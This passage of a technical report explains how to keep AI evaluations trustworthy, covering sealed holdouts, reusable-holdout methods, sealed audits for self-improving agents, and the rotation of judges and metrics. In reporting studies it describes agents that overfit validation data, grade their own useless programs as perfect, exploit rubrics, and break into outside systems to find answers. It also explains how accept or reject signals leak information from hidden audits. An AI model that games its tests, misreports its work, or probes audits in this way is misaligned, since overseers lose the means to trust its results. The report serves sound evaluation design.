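| The share of correct outputs, but not the judge's error rates | Nothing new for Rogan–Gladen; new labels for prediction-powered inference |
| The kinds of task | New labels, or separate error rates for each kind of task |
| The system being scored | New labels from that system |

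The first row also applies when a company updates the model behind a judge without changing the model's name, so it helps to save the labelled outputs and run the judge on them regularly. A later section covers replacing a judge on purpose.

Fiedler also gives a checklist of what to report: the method of correction, the source and number of the labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the kinds of uncertainty the interval covers. For the worked example, a report could read: "We estimate that 70% of outputs were correct (95% interval 67–74%, covering sampling error in both the judged and the labelled outputs). The judge passed 80% of 10,000 outputs. We corrected this with PPI++, using human labels for another 400 outputs drawn at random from the same system. The judge's sensitivity was 96% and its specificity 60%."

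## Keeping the held-out set sealed and limiting its reuse

Independent labels can lose their independence even if nobody changes them. Each time a developer scores a version on the held-out set and uses the result to decide what to build next, a little information about those cases passes into the system. After enough rounds, the score partly measures how closely the developer has tuned the system to those cases.

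### One hundred equal versions

Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a system, each truly 70% accurate, and scores them all on the same 200 cases. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the best version will appear to be about 78% accurate. The eight-point improvement isn't real, even though every label was correct and nobody cheated. On 200 fresh cases, that version would probably score around 70%.

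| Versions tried | Expected exaggeration with 200 cases | With 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 8.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 10.5 points | 3.3 points |

Real versions of one system tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller. If any two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected exaggeration with 100 versions and 200 cases is about four points instead of eight.

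*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows the same effect on Chatbot Arena. A company that privately tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best result can raise its score, even when the variants are identical copies.

A standard statistical correction for the number of tests is enough if all 100 versions exist before the developer sees any scores, but not if the developer designs later versions in response to earlier scores. Suppose someone submits 100 sheets of random guesses on a test of 200 yes/no questions. The luckiest sheet will score about 59%. The guesser can do better by reversing the answers on every sheet that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 100. The vote will score about 71% on those 200 questions but 50% on any others. This works because each score gives a little information about the correct answers, and the vote combines that information,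 even though the guesser never saw the answers themselves.

### Separate sets, the reusable holdout and the Ladder

The oldest protection is to tune on one set and report on another. Competition sites such as Kaggle do this by splitting the test data between a public leaderboard, which teams see during the contest, and a private one that decides the final ranking.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, used a stricter version for an agent that enters such competitions. The agent could train on 80% of the labelled data. Another 10% guided its search, but a separate program scored its solutions and returned only the score. The last 10% was used only to choose the final solution, and the reported result came from the competition's own test data. Choosing the best of five equally good finalists on 200 cases inflates the winner's score by nearly four points through luck alone,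 so the published score should come from data that wasn't used to choose the winner.

A final set works once. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a *reusable holdout* that can answer many questions. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. The developer studies the tuning data freely, but can reach the sealed set only through the algorithm.
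2. For each new version, the algorithm calculates the score on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold (one point, say, with some random noise added), it returns the tuning score. The developer learns only that this score holds up.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the sealed score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

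The noise makes it hard to infer anything about a single case. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the guarantee is far too conservative to follow in practice. With the constants in their theorem, answering 1,000 questions to within five points with 95% confidence, allowing for up to ten that reveal overfitting, would take about 70 million cases.

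They also give a simpler argument, which later methods rely on. If the developer has received *k* bits of feedback, there are at most 2^*k* possible feedback histories, and so at most 2^*k* versions the developer could test next. The chance of a misleading result is therefore at most 2^*k* times what it would be for a version chosen in advance, and short answers keep that multiplier small.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied this idea to leaderboards. Their rule releases a new score only if

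new score > best score so far + *η*,

where *η* is a fixed margin, and it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Of the 100 sheets of random guesses, only about five would set a new record even with no margin, so the guesser would learn almost nothing about the other 95. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder, the worst-case error grows roughly as the cube root of log(*k*)/*n* for *k* submissions and *n* cases, so extra submissions do little harm.

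The Ladder limits what developers can learn from the set, but luck can still inflate the scores it reports. With 200 cases and a small margin, it would report nearly 78% for the best of the 100 equal versions. It also needs a single running record shared by everyone, or failing that, one for each team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An agent that runs 50 copies of itself counts as a participant with 50 accounts.

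### How much overfitting happens in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with less overfitting than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a study by Recht and colleagues that rebuilt the test sets of two famous image benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. A review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little serious overfitting.

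Bertran and colleagues then ran Claude-based research agents on eight datasets. Scores on the reused validation data stayed close to scores on data that the agents never queried. In a second experiment, they told the agents only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores, so hiding the scores may hurt performance very little.

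When the agents could instead read the validation data itself and were told to maximise the score by any means, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. To detect such gaps, the researchers had a model summarise each strategy in at most 128 tokens (word fragments) and gave the summary to a fresh agent without access to the validation data. The fresh agent failed to match the reported result at all 38 of those checkpoints, and at only six of the other 64.

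Most of the reassuring results come from large sets. Every validation set in the ordinary runs had at least 5,000 examples, 25 times as many as in the 100-version example. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, tested small sets against an attacker who saw only the released scores. With exact scores and 8,000 queries against 200 cases, the attacker overfitted the set in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores, using the Ladder, drawing fresh samples or releasing a single score kept the exaggeration below the researchers' threshold. The attack also failed on every set of 3,200 or more cases, though it succeeded on every set of 800 or fewer.

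### Agents that write their own tests

A sealed set doesn't help if the choice of which version to keep depends on something else. Agents that improve their own code often make that choice by running tests they wrote themselves, because no person can write a new specification after every edit.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this with programs that play Atari games. Each run began with a weak program and an initial set of tests. For ten rounds, a language model read the code and the test results, then rewrote both the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score from 0 to 1. The researchers separately measured each final program's average score over 30 complete games that the agent never saw, with changes such as controls that sometimes repeat the last action. They call the discrepancy between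 the two measures the *verifier–deployment gap*.

Seven models each worked on five games. All 35 runs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 programs scored below the reference for random play. These are the results for three of the models, with self-scores in brackets:

| Game | Random play | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.9 (0.91) | 7.4 (1.00) | 0.0 (0.92) |
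| Pong | −20.7 | −16.2 (0.90) | −21.0 (1.00) | −21.0 (0.92) |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 282.3 (0.86) | 271.8 (1.00) | 0.0 (0.95) |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 71.3 (0.70) | 0.0 (1.00) | 0.0 (0.96) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 1,572.3 (0.81) | 879.0 (1.00) | 180.0 (0.93) |

GPT-5.5 gave itself the maximum score in every game, including one in which its program scored zero. Of these three models, Gemini-3-Flash had the lowest self-scores and the best programs.

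The count of 15 needs some care because six of the programs scored −21.0 in Pong, the worst possible result but only 0.3 points below random play at −20.7. A self-score is also a pass rate on whatever the agent chose to test, so 0.90 doesn't imply good play. But an agent that relies on that number to accept its own edits can't tell that the program is useless.

Some agents never found a good program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a program that scored 17.6, replaced it with one that scored 7.5, found another that scored 18.1, and finished with one that scored 12.2. Its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100% throughout.

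### The sealed audit, step by step

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose a Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but a *sealed audit* decides whether each new version replaces the old one. The audit here is a fixed set of hidden games, separate from the 30 that measure final performance. One round goes as follows:

1. The system holds the current program and its tests. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
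2. The system checks that the submission runs at all. If it doesn't, the system keeps the current version and returns "reject".
3. It runs the new tests on the new program and stores the self-score for the researchers. This score plays no part in the decision.
4. It plays the hidden games with the current program and records the average score, *b*.
5. It does the same with the new program and records the average, *c*.
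6. It sets an allowance for small losses, *δ* = max(*δ*_min, *ρ*|*b*|), which is a fixed minimum or a fixed fraction *ρ* of the current score, whichever is larger.
7. It accepts the new program and tests together if *c* ≥ *b* − *δ*. Otherwise it keeps both of the old ones.
8. It tells the agent "accept" or "reject" and nothing else. The hidden games, the scores and the allowance all stay secret.

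If the current program scores 14 and the allowance is 10%, a new one must score at least 12.6. The rule blocks a single large loss but not a series of small ones, because each accepted program becomes the next standard. Ten successive losses of 10% would all pass and leave about 35% of the original score. Comparing each candidate with the best version so far, as well as the current one, would prevent this.

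Guo and colleagues also explain why a gate that sees only the agent's own evidence can fail however cleverly someone designs it. Imagine one harmless edit and one harmful edit that produce nearly the same test results. Any rule that accepts the harmless edit will usually accept the harmful one too, and a rule strict enough to reject the harmful edit will usually reject the harmless one. In symbols,

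*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − TV,

where *α* is the chance of rejecting a harmless edit and *β* is the chance of accepting a harmful one. TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of edit give to the same observable result. The proof takes one line. The gate accepts harmless edits with probability 1 − *α* and harmful ones with probability *β*, and those two probabilities can't differ by more than TV.

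Suppose the gate's only input is whether the agent's tests pass, and they pass after 95% of harmless edits and 90% of harmful ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the test results for harmless and harmful edits is then 0.05, so the rates at which the gate rejects harmless edits and accepts harmful ones must add up to at least 95%. Other self-written tests may be more informative. The same bound applies to a sealed audit, which helps only if it separates harmful edits from harmless ones better than the agent's tests do.

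### What the audit added

Guo and colleagues compared six ways of accepting edits in Breakout, with three runs for each model and condition. The *self-test gate* accepted or rejected edits using the agent's own tests, and restored the old program and tests after a rejection. In two of the conditions, the researchers tried to make the agent's tests stricter, either by allowing only changes that strengthened the tests or by requiring the program to beat a trivial baseline.

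| Model | No protection | Tests may only get stricter | Must beat a trivial baseline | Self-test gate | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
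| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Each kind of stricter self-written test left four of the six models worse off than no protection, probably because an agent can write a demanding test for the wrong conditions. All six models did better with the sealed audit than with no protection. Revealing the audit's scores to the agent lowered the result for five models and made no difference to the sixth.

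But the agents didn't make the same number of proposals in each condition, so some of the audit's lead may come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison with four models and equal numbers of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with the sealed audit. So the self-test gate, which used no outside evidence but could reject an edit and restore the old version, produced about four-fifths of the improvement. It did slightly better than the audit for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 16.4 against 16.2. Agents reached similar peak scores in all three conditions, but unprotected agents then lost an average of 6.9 points, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 for agents with the two gates.

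These results support a gate with rollback more firmly than they support sealing. Each condition had only three runs, and the scores varied widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 with the sealed audit, but its best and worst runs were 52 points apart. The evidence that sealing helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. Five models performed differently when scores were hidden, and all five did better. If revealing the scores made no difference, that would happen only about 3% of the time.

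In three other games, the sealed audit improved nine of twelve results, tied two and slightly worsened one. One of the nine is doubtful because Guo and colleagues give two unprotected scores for GPT-5.5 in Ms. Pac-Man, 779 in this comparison and 879 in their main results. Its score with the audit was 801, which is higher than only the first.

The audit can also be wrong. In a longer Breakout run, the second version that SEAL accepted raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but its score in the separate hidden games fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the agent never recovered the loss. Some of the drop may be noise, since the hidden-game score also comes from only 30 games.

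### Why a hidden audit still needs a statistical argument

Hiding the audit stops the agent from reading it, but every "accept" or "reject" still reveals some information about it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) makes this point about SEAL and gives an extreme example. Suppose an audit is one secret task drawn at random from 100, and each candidate program can do exactly one of the 100 tasks, a different one each time. The first candidate has a 1% chance of passing. Each rejection rules out a task, so the chance rises to 2% by the fifty-first candidate, and the hundredth is certain to pass if all the others have failed. The agent is therefore sure to get a program accepted, even though that program can do only 1% of the tasks.

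Lu's solution is to use fresh cases for every decision. For each of *m* new cases, the evaluator subtracts the old version's score from the new version's, with scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator accepts the new version only if the average difference exceeds

*τ* + *B* + √(2 ln(1/*δ*)/*m*).

Here *τ* is the smallest improvement worth having, and *δ* is the risk of false acceptance the evaluator allows for this decision. The risks for all decisions, including those that end in rejection, must add up to the total the evaluator will tolerate. *B* allows for a mismatch between the audit and real use, which no number of audit cases can reveal. In the Breakout run above, the audit score rose by 1.5 points while the score in the separate games fell by 3.8, a mismatch of 5.3 points.

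Using fresh cases for every decision requires many cases. Suppose an evaluator wants to make 20 decisions with a total risk of 5%, and sets both *τ* and *B* to zero. Accepting a version that is five points better on the new cases would take about 4,800 cases per decision, or 96,000 in total.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust*, found a way to reuse the same cases. Their method, REUSE, also returns only the decision. Since an agent can adapt only to the decisions it has seen, the researchers count every history of decisions that could have occurred and divide the permitted risk among them. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances and with *K* candidates to compare, each candidate gets a risk of

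*δ* = *α*/[*t*(*t* + 1)(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)],

where *α* is the total risk (not the rejection rate above) and C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which *p* of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. The test looks only at cases where exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the new version is no better, it should win no more than about half of them.

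The standard of proof rises quickly. Take a total risk of 5%, one candidate per round and 100 cases on which the versions differ. In the first round, the new version has to win 62 of the 100. In round 20, after three acceptances, it has to win 79. (Both figures leave out a share of the risk that REUSE reserves for estimating the size of the gain.)

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task of classifying forest cover, with 30 runs of 200 rounds and a reused set of 2,000 cases. A simple rule that accepted whichever candidate scored highest accepted about 390 candidates, 75 of which did not improve performance on 50,000 unseen cases. REUSE accepted about 96, all of them real improvements. The final systems were still almost equally good, with gains of 7.04 points for the simple rule and 7.02 for REUSE. On this task, the benefit of strict error control was a record of improvements that the developer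 could trust. Such a record matters more when a false improvement could do harm.

### Operating rules

Someone who doesn't build the system should hold the cases and run the scoring on a machine that neither the developers nor the agent can read. The questions need to stay hidden as well as the labels, because a capable agent can work out the answers or go looking for them, as the OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face's systems.

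Developers should get only "accept" or "reject" for each version tested on the held-out set, without scores or lists of failed cases. The tuning set can supply the failures they need to learn from. Whoever keeps the held-out set can publish the score when they retire the set, along with the number of times it was used.

The holder should set the number of queries before the first one and count every query from every team, account and copy of an agent, including queries that end in rejection. The table shows roughly how far ahead a new version must be on the sealed set before the holder accepts it. It assumes one candidate per decision, two versions that differ on 10% of cases, and a 5% risk of any false acceptance over the life of the set. It divides that risk equally among all possible histories of yes/no decisions, which is simpler than REUSE and usually stricter after many rounds.

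| Cases in the sealed set | 1 decision | 10 decisions | 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 points | 9 points | No lead is enough |
| 2,000 | 1.3 points | 2.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 20,000 | 0.4 points | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |

A set of 200 cases can therefore support one important decision, or a few if the expected gains are very large, but it can't guide daily development.

Developers should retire the whole held-out set when its allowed queries run out, as with the reusable holdout. They should retire a single case sooner if they have used it to fix a fault, or if its text has appeared in any source that the system or its training data could include. Retired cases can move to the tuning set and be replaced with newly labelled ones. Developers must not decide whether to retire a case based on whether the current system gets it right, because removing the cases it fails would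 raise its score without improving the system.

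## Changing test cases, judges and metrics over time

When an evaluator replaces the test cases, the judge or the metric, the scores from before and after the change can't show on their own whether the system has improved. But if an evaluation never changes, developers have unlimited time to fit their systems to it. *Rotation* is the planned replacement of test cases, judges or metrics so that none of them stays a target for long.

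The three kinds of rotation address different failures. New cases help when a system has learned particular questions, through tuning or because the questions leaked into its training data. A different judge helps when developers have tuned a system to one judge's habits, such as a preference for long answers. A different metric helps when the old one left something out. For example, a support team scored only on how many tickets it closes may ignore whether customers come back with the same problem, and new tickets or a new judge won't fix that omission.

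### The error that rotation leaves behind

Let *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on be the metrics in a rotation, each with its own cases and judge. The score on metric *j* is

*M*ⱼ = *Q* + *e*ⱼ + *s*,

where *Q* is the system's true quality, *e*ⱼ is the error peculiar to that metric and *s* is the error that all the metrics share.

Suppose developers tune a system against *M*₁ and its score rises by ten points, with three from *Q*, four from *e*₁ and three from *s*. When the evaluator switches to *M*₂, the four points from *e*₁ disappear and the gain shrinks to six. Only the three points from *Q* are real, and switching to *M*₃ or *M*₄ will not expose the three from *s*. Developers who expect the switch have less reason to tune for *e*₁, but as much reason as before to tune for *s*.

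Rotating among self-derived metrics therefore doesn't supply ground truth. In the earlier worked audit, an assistant cited an outdated policy on parental leave. Its test questions, its verdicts, the agreement between its runs and its completion reports could all reflect the same mistake, and an evaluator could rotate among the four for years without finding it. One metric with independent labels would expose the mistake because those labels wouldn't share it.

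Judges from different companies can share an error too, as the section on agreement showed. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked student projects that human teaching assistants had already marked. All seven gave lower marks on average, by between 6 points out of 100 (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 48 (GPT-6 Sol). If the seven took equal turns as judge, the average mark would be about 28 points below the assistants' average. The assistants may have been generous, and the models worked without a report on how the students' code ran, so the gap isn't all model error. But rotating among the seven wouldn't show how much of the gap is due to model error.

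### What hospitals and schools found

Public services have tried to manage people by published metrics for much longer. From 2001, the English health service gave each of its organisations a yearly "star rating" based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers whose organisations did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compare this with Soviet production targets, which had three well-documented faults:

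- **Ratchet effects.** If next year's target depends on this year's result, managers hold back. A sensible Soviet director beat the plan by 5%, but never by 25%.
- **Threshold effects.** Organisations that already exceed a target can let their performance slip down to it.
- **Output distortions.** Managers neglect whatever nobody measures, such as quality.

One target in England was for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair that many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. Practices met the target, but patients who wanted to book for the following week were worse off.

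Another target was for ambulances to arrive within eight minutes at 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. Under such a target, an ambulance that arrives five seconds late counts the same as one half an hour late. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* compares the target's effects across UK countries and examines evidence of gaming in England.

Bevan and Hood point out that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, the government can't tell whether all is well, unmeasured work has suffered, the organisation has met the targets but missed their purpose, or somebody has manipulated the data.

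Managers can game a target in these ways only if they know what it will measure, which is the basic argument for unpredictable measurement. Inspectors would soon catch a practice that refused advance bookings if they sometimes measured how many patients got an appointment on the day they wanted. However, the star ratings used published targets, so they are evidence that predictable measurement does harm, but they don't test whether unpredictable measurement would prevent it.

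School testing has a more developed remedy. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) trace inflated scores mainly to features that recur predictably from one year's test to the next. For example, a preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised students to memorise side ratios such as 3:4:5, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually had whole-number answers.

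A topic's *effective test weight* is the change in the test score per unit of improvement on that topic, and its *inference weight* is its importance to what the test is supposed to measure. Score inflation arises when the two weights differ. If geometry makes up 40% of a test but only 10% of the curriculum, a ten-point gain in geometry alone raises the test score by four points but mastery of the curriculum by only one.

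One proposal is to put *audit items* inside the live test. A content audit item covers a part of the curriculum that the test usually omits. A style audit item covers a familiar topic in an unfamiliar form, such as a line that slopes downwards when earlier tests always used upward slopes. If scores rise over a few years by 12 points on ordinary items but only 4 on audit items, most of the gain is probably specific to the usual test. Earlier studies compared the main test with a separate one that had no consequences, but students may not try as hard there. They can't easily hold back on audit items mixed in with the rest.

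Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) reported the first three trials in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, using mathematics tests on which earlier work had already found inflation. The audit items worked as expected in many cases, although the design was strongly biased towards underestimating inflation. Briggs (2010) had argued for experiments instead of audit items in *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. An experiment with random assignment could show what caused a gap between two kinds of item, whereas the gap itself might only mean that the audit items had become relatively harder.

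An evaluator of AI systems can quite easily borrow the idea of audit items by having some cases in each round test the same skills with new wording, different numbers or another answer format.

### Undisclosed weights, fairness and guidance

An evaluator can also publish the list of metrics but hide how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, using a model in which a worker knows which of two tasks is easier and the employer doesn't. Hiding the weights can make a worker who dislikes risk spread effort over both tasks, and in some conditions it works better than any published scheme.

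An example shows why a developer's dislike of risk matters. Suppose a developer has 100 hours to improve two skills, and each hour adds either 1 point in arithmetic or 0.9 points in reading tables. If the evaluator announces equal weights, the developer spends every hour on arithmetic, for an average of 50 points. Suppose instead that the evaluator will count only one skill, chosen by a secret coin toss. Spending every hour on arithmetic would then give either 100 points or none, while splitting the time almost equally would give about 47 points whichever skill counts. A cautious developer would give up about three points on average to avoid the gamble, and would improve both skills, but a developer who cares only about the average score would still ignore tables.

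This probably makes hidden weights less useful in training. Training normally increases a model's average reward, so the model would behave like the second developer, and published equal weights would work just as well. A company that fears a single bad published result is more like the first developer.

Unpredictable measurement can be unfair. A system that is scored by the strictest judge, or tested in the month when cost has the most weight, gets a lower score through bad luck. Using the same randomly drawn cases, judges and weights for every system removes most of the unfairness between competitors, and averaging scores over several draws before an important decision reduces the rest.

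Hiding the metric also takes away guidance, so developers may work on the wrong things. Bevan and Hood note that explicit targets often appealed to public managers because the alternative could be a "double bind", in which objectives were conflicting and partly unstated and managers failed whatever they did. A reasonable compromise is to publish the objectives but keep the sample secret. For example, a school can announce that its exam covers straight-line graphs without revealing which way the lines will slope.

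### Refreshing the questions

Two benchmarks for language models replace their questions regularly. LiveBench takes questions from recent sources, such as new mathematics competitions, and marks answers against a key instead of using a judge model. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so an evaluator can choose problems newer than a model's training data.

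Whether a test question is new depends on the model being tested. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) tested its code-writing method on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, using problems from after March 2025. Those problems may be new to a model trained in 2024, but a model trained in 2026 could have seen many of them along with their solutions. Comparing the two models on that set could favour the newer one because of this exposure. An evaluator should start the test period after the latest training date of any model in the comparison.

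Changing a benchmark's questions does not change its judge or metric. If the benchmark accepts any program that passes its tests, a model that has learned to write code that passes but is hard to maintain will do just as well on next month's problems.

### Taking turns among judges

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of verdicts among several judges. Five models each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and each model also judged all the answers. The judges differed widely in severity. Gemini 3 Flash gave its own answers 9.88 out of 10 on average, while GPT-5.2 gave the same answers 8.20. An evaluator switching from Gemini to GPT-5.2 as the judge would have recorded a fall of 1.7 points with no change in the system.

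Adding questions doesn't remove a judge's offset. With one judge and one answer per question, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the overall scores. Zhu and colleagues' solution is to shuffle the questions and have the judges take turns, so that each marks an equal share of every model's answers. The judges' average offsets from the panel's mean then cancel. The researchers compared four ways of using five verdicts per question, by how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

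| How the evaluator uses five verdicts per question | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge marks five answers | 51% |
| A random judge marks each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges mark one answer | 27% |
| The judges take turns over five answers | 20% |

Having five judges take turns, each marking a different answer, works better than having all five mark the same one. It covers five answers with the same number of judgments, which also averages out variation in what the model writes. The advantage depends on the task. On MindEval, which simulates mental health support, a single judge picked a different top model 20% of the time, and the other three methods never did.

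These percentages measure agreement with the panel, and Zhu and colleagues say that a bias shared by all five judges stays in the score. The panel also included a weak judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored itself as tied for first place although the panel ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues see this as consistent with self-preference, but Qwen scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell them apart. A rotation uses such a judge as often as the best one.

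Using one judge this year and another next year, instead of having judges take turns within each evaluation, would add the whole difference in their severity to the trend. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes such a difference in a chat-based university exam. Claude Fable 5 regraded the students' transcripts and matched the original automatic grade in 35% of cases. Two later judges matched each other in 65% of cases, and the original grader was at the lenient end. Two of the paper's authors agreed on six grades out of ten, so the later judges' agreement doesn't show which grades were right.

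The software around a judge can matter as much as the judge. The most lenient grader in Zheng and Hsu's study recognised nearly all the correct answers, but only after the system was sent a follow-up prompt where necessary. Before those prompts, it recognised 25 of the 72, because it often couldn't find the number in a long reply. If a team added such a prompt halfway through the year, its scores would rise sharply even if the analysis hadn't improved.

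### Evaluators that change along with the agent

Automatic search makes the timing of changes more important. A program that improves an agent may compare thousands of versions, and if the evaluator changes halfway, their scores no longer mean the same thing. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, designed a way to replace the evaluator during such a search. The search produces new versions of an agent and of its evaluator, such as a writer of scientific papers and a reviewer. It works like this:

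1. One evaluator stays fixed for a whole period and scores every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of cases with independent labels.
3. At the end of the period, the evaluator with the best result on that set takes over. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Scores from other sources, such as software tests, remain.
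5. The next period is twice as long.

The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of each evaluator's plausible accuracy. An evaluator that was right on 80 of 100 cases gets about 73%, while a rival that was right on 9 of 10 gets only about 64%. The rival has higher raw accuracy, but ten cases are too few for it to replace the first evaluator.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues explain in a blog post that erasing the old scores mattered most. In a control run that kept them, the new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents, so the search continued to favour versions that the old evaluator had scored highly.

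The periods lengthen to limit the amount of re-scoring. In a search with 12,288 evaluations, checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 8,192 evaluations would require at most 16,383 re-scorings in total. Re-scoring every earlier result after each evaluation would require about 75 million.

These are the main results, compared with a similar search that kept its evaluator fixed:

| Task | Who or what measured the result | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
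|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | Software tests on 28 held-out tasks | 75.0% passed | 82.1% passed |
| Polyglot (programming) | Software tests on 166 held-out tasks | 69.9% passed | 71.7% passed |
| Olympiad proofs | Three model graders, from 0 to 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Scientific papers | Four model reviewers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted |

The programming results were measured against the best standard but show the smallest gains. The lead is 23 tasks to 21 on DeepSWE and 119 to 116 on Polyglot, although the Polyglot search also used fewer tokens. In both cases, software tests guided the search too, and the changing evaluator added a further signal.

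The largest gain comes from papers that no person assessed. One reviewer accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the writer. Without it, acceptance still rises from about 26% to 44%, so that reviewer's bias doesn't explain the gain, but all four could overrate the same kind of text. In the proof results, the best prover scored 4.33 and a hand-built one scored 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues removed the grader that had evolved alongside the best prover, the best prover scored 4.03 and the hand-built one 4.08, though the best prover still beat the fixed-evaluator one.

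The experiments support replacing a judge that agents have learned to satisfy. In a version that kept the same reviewer throughout, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers and could no longer separate good ones from bad. It was right on 78% of the labelled papers, compared with 91% for the reviewer found when the system allowed replacement.

The system can also add the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted to the next reviewer's test, and reward it for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted machine-written and human papers at similar rates, whereas the one from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. But the new reviewer's accuracy on held-out human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are the right goal only if the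 two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody had measured that.

A fixed labelled set prevents drift but limits what an evaluator can learn. If the original conference reviewers undervalued careful replication, an evaluator selected to match their decisions will probably undervalue it too. Repeatedly choosing the best evaluator on about 100 labelled cases also exaggerates its accuracy, because the highest score is partly luck. Iacob and colleagues kept a separate test set for this reason.

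#### How many labels such a system needs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, used far fewer labels. Their method builds a metric from small detectors that each look for one kind of fault. It selects combinations that agree with ten labelled examples and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs, then audits the result on a second labelled set kept out of the selection. The metric guides an agent that is improving its own skills.

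Across programming, database queries and report writing, this approach achieved 88–110% of the improvement that the same agent made with true answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on labelled examples, the metric collapsed into an uninformative detector. In report writing, the agent learned to exploit the rubric, and an independent judge detected this. After the researchers repaired one detector, a judge preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs it could decide.

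The second labelled set is as important as the first because ten examples are very few for choosing among many metrics. A detector that is wrong on 20% of cases has an 11% chance of getting all ten right, so about 11 out of 100 independent detectors of that quality would have a perfect record.

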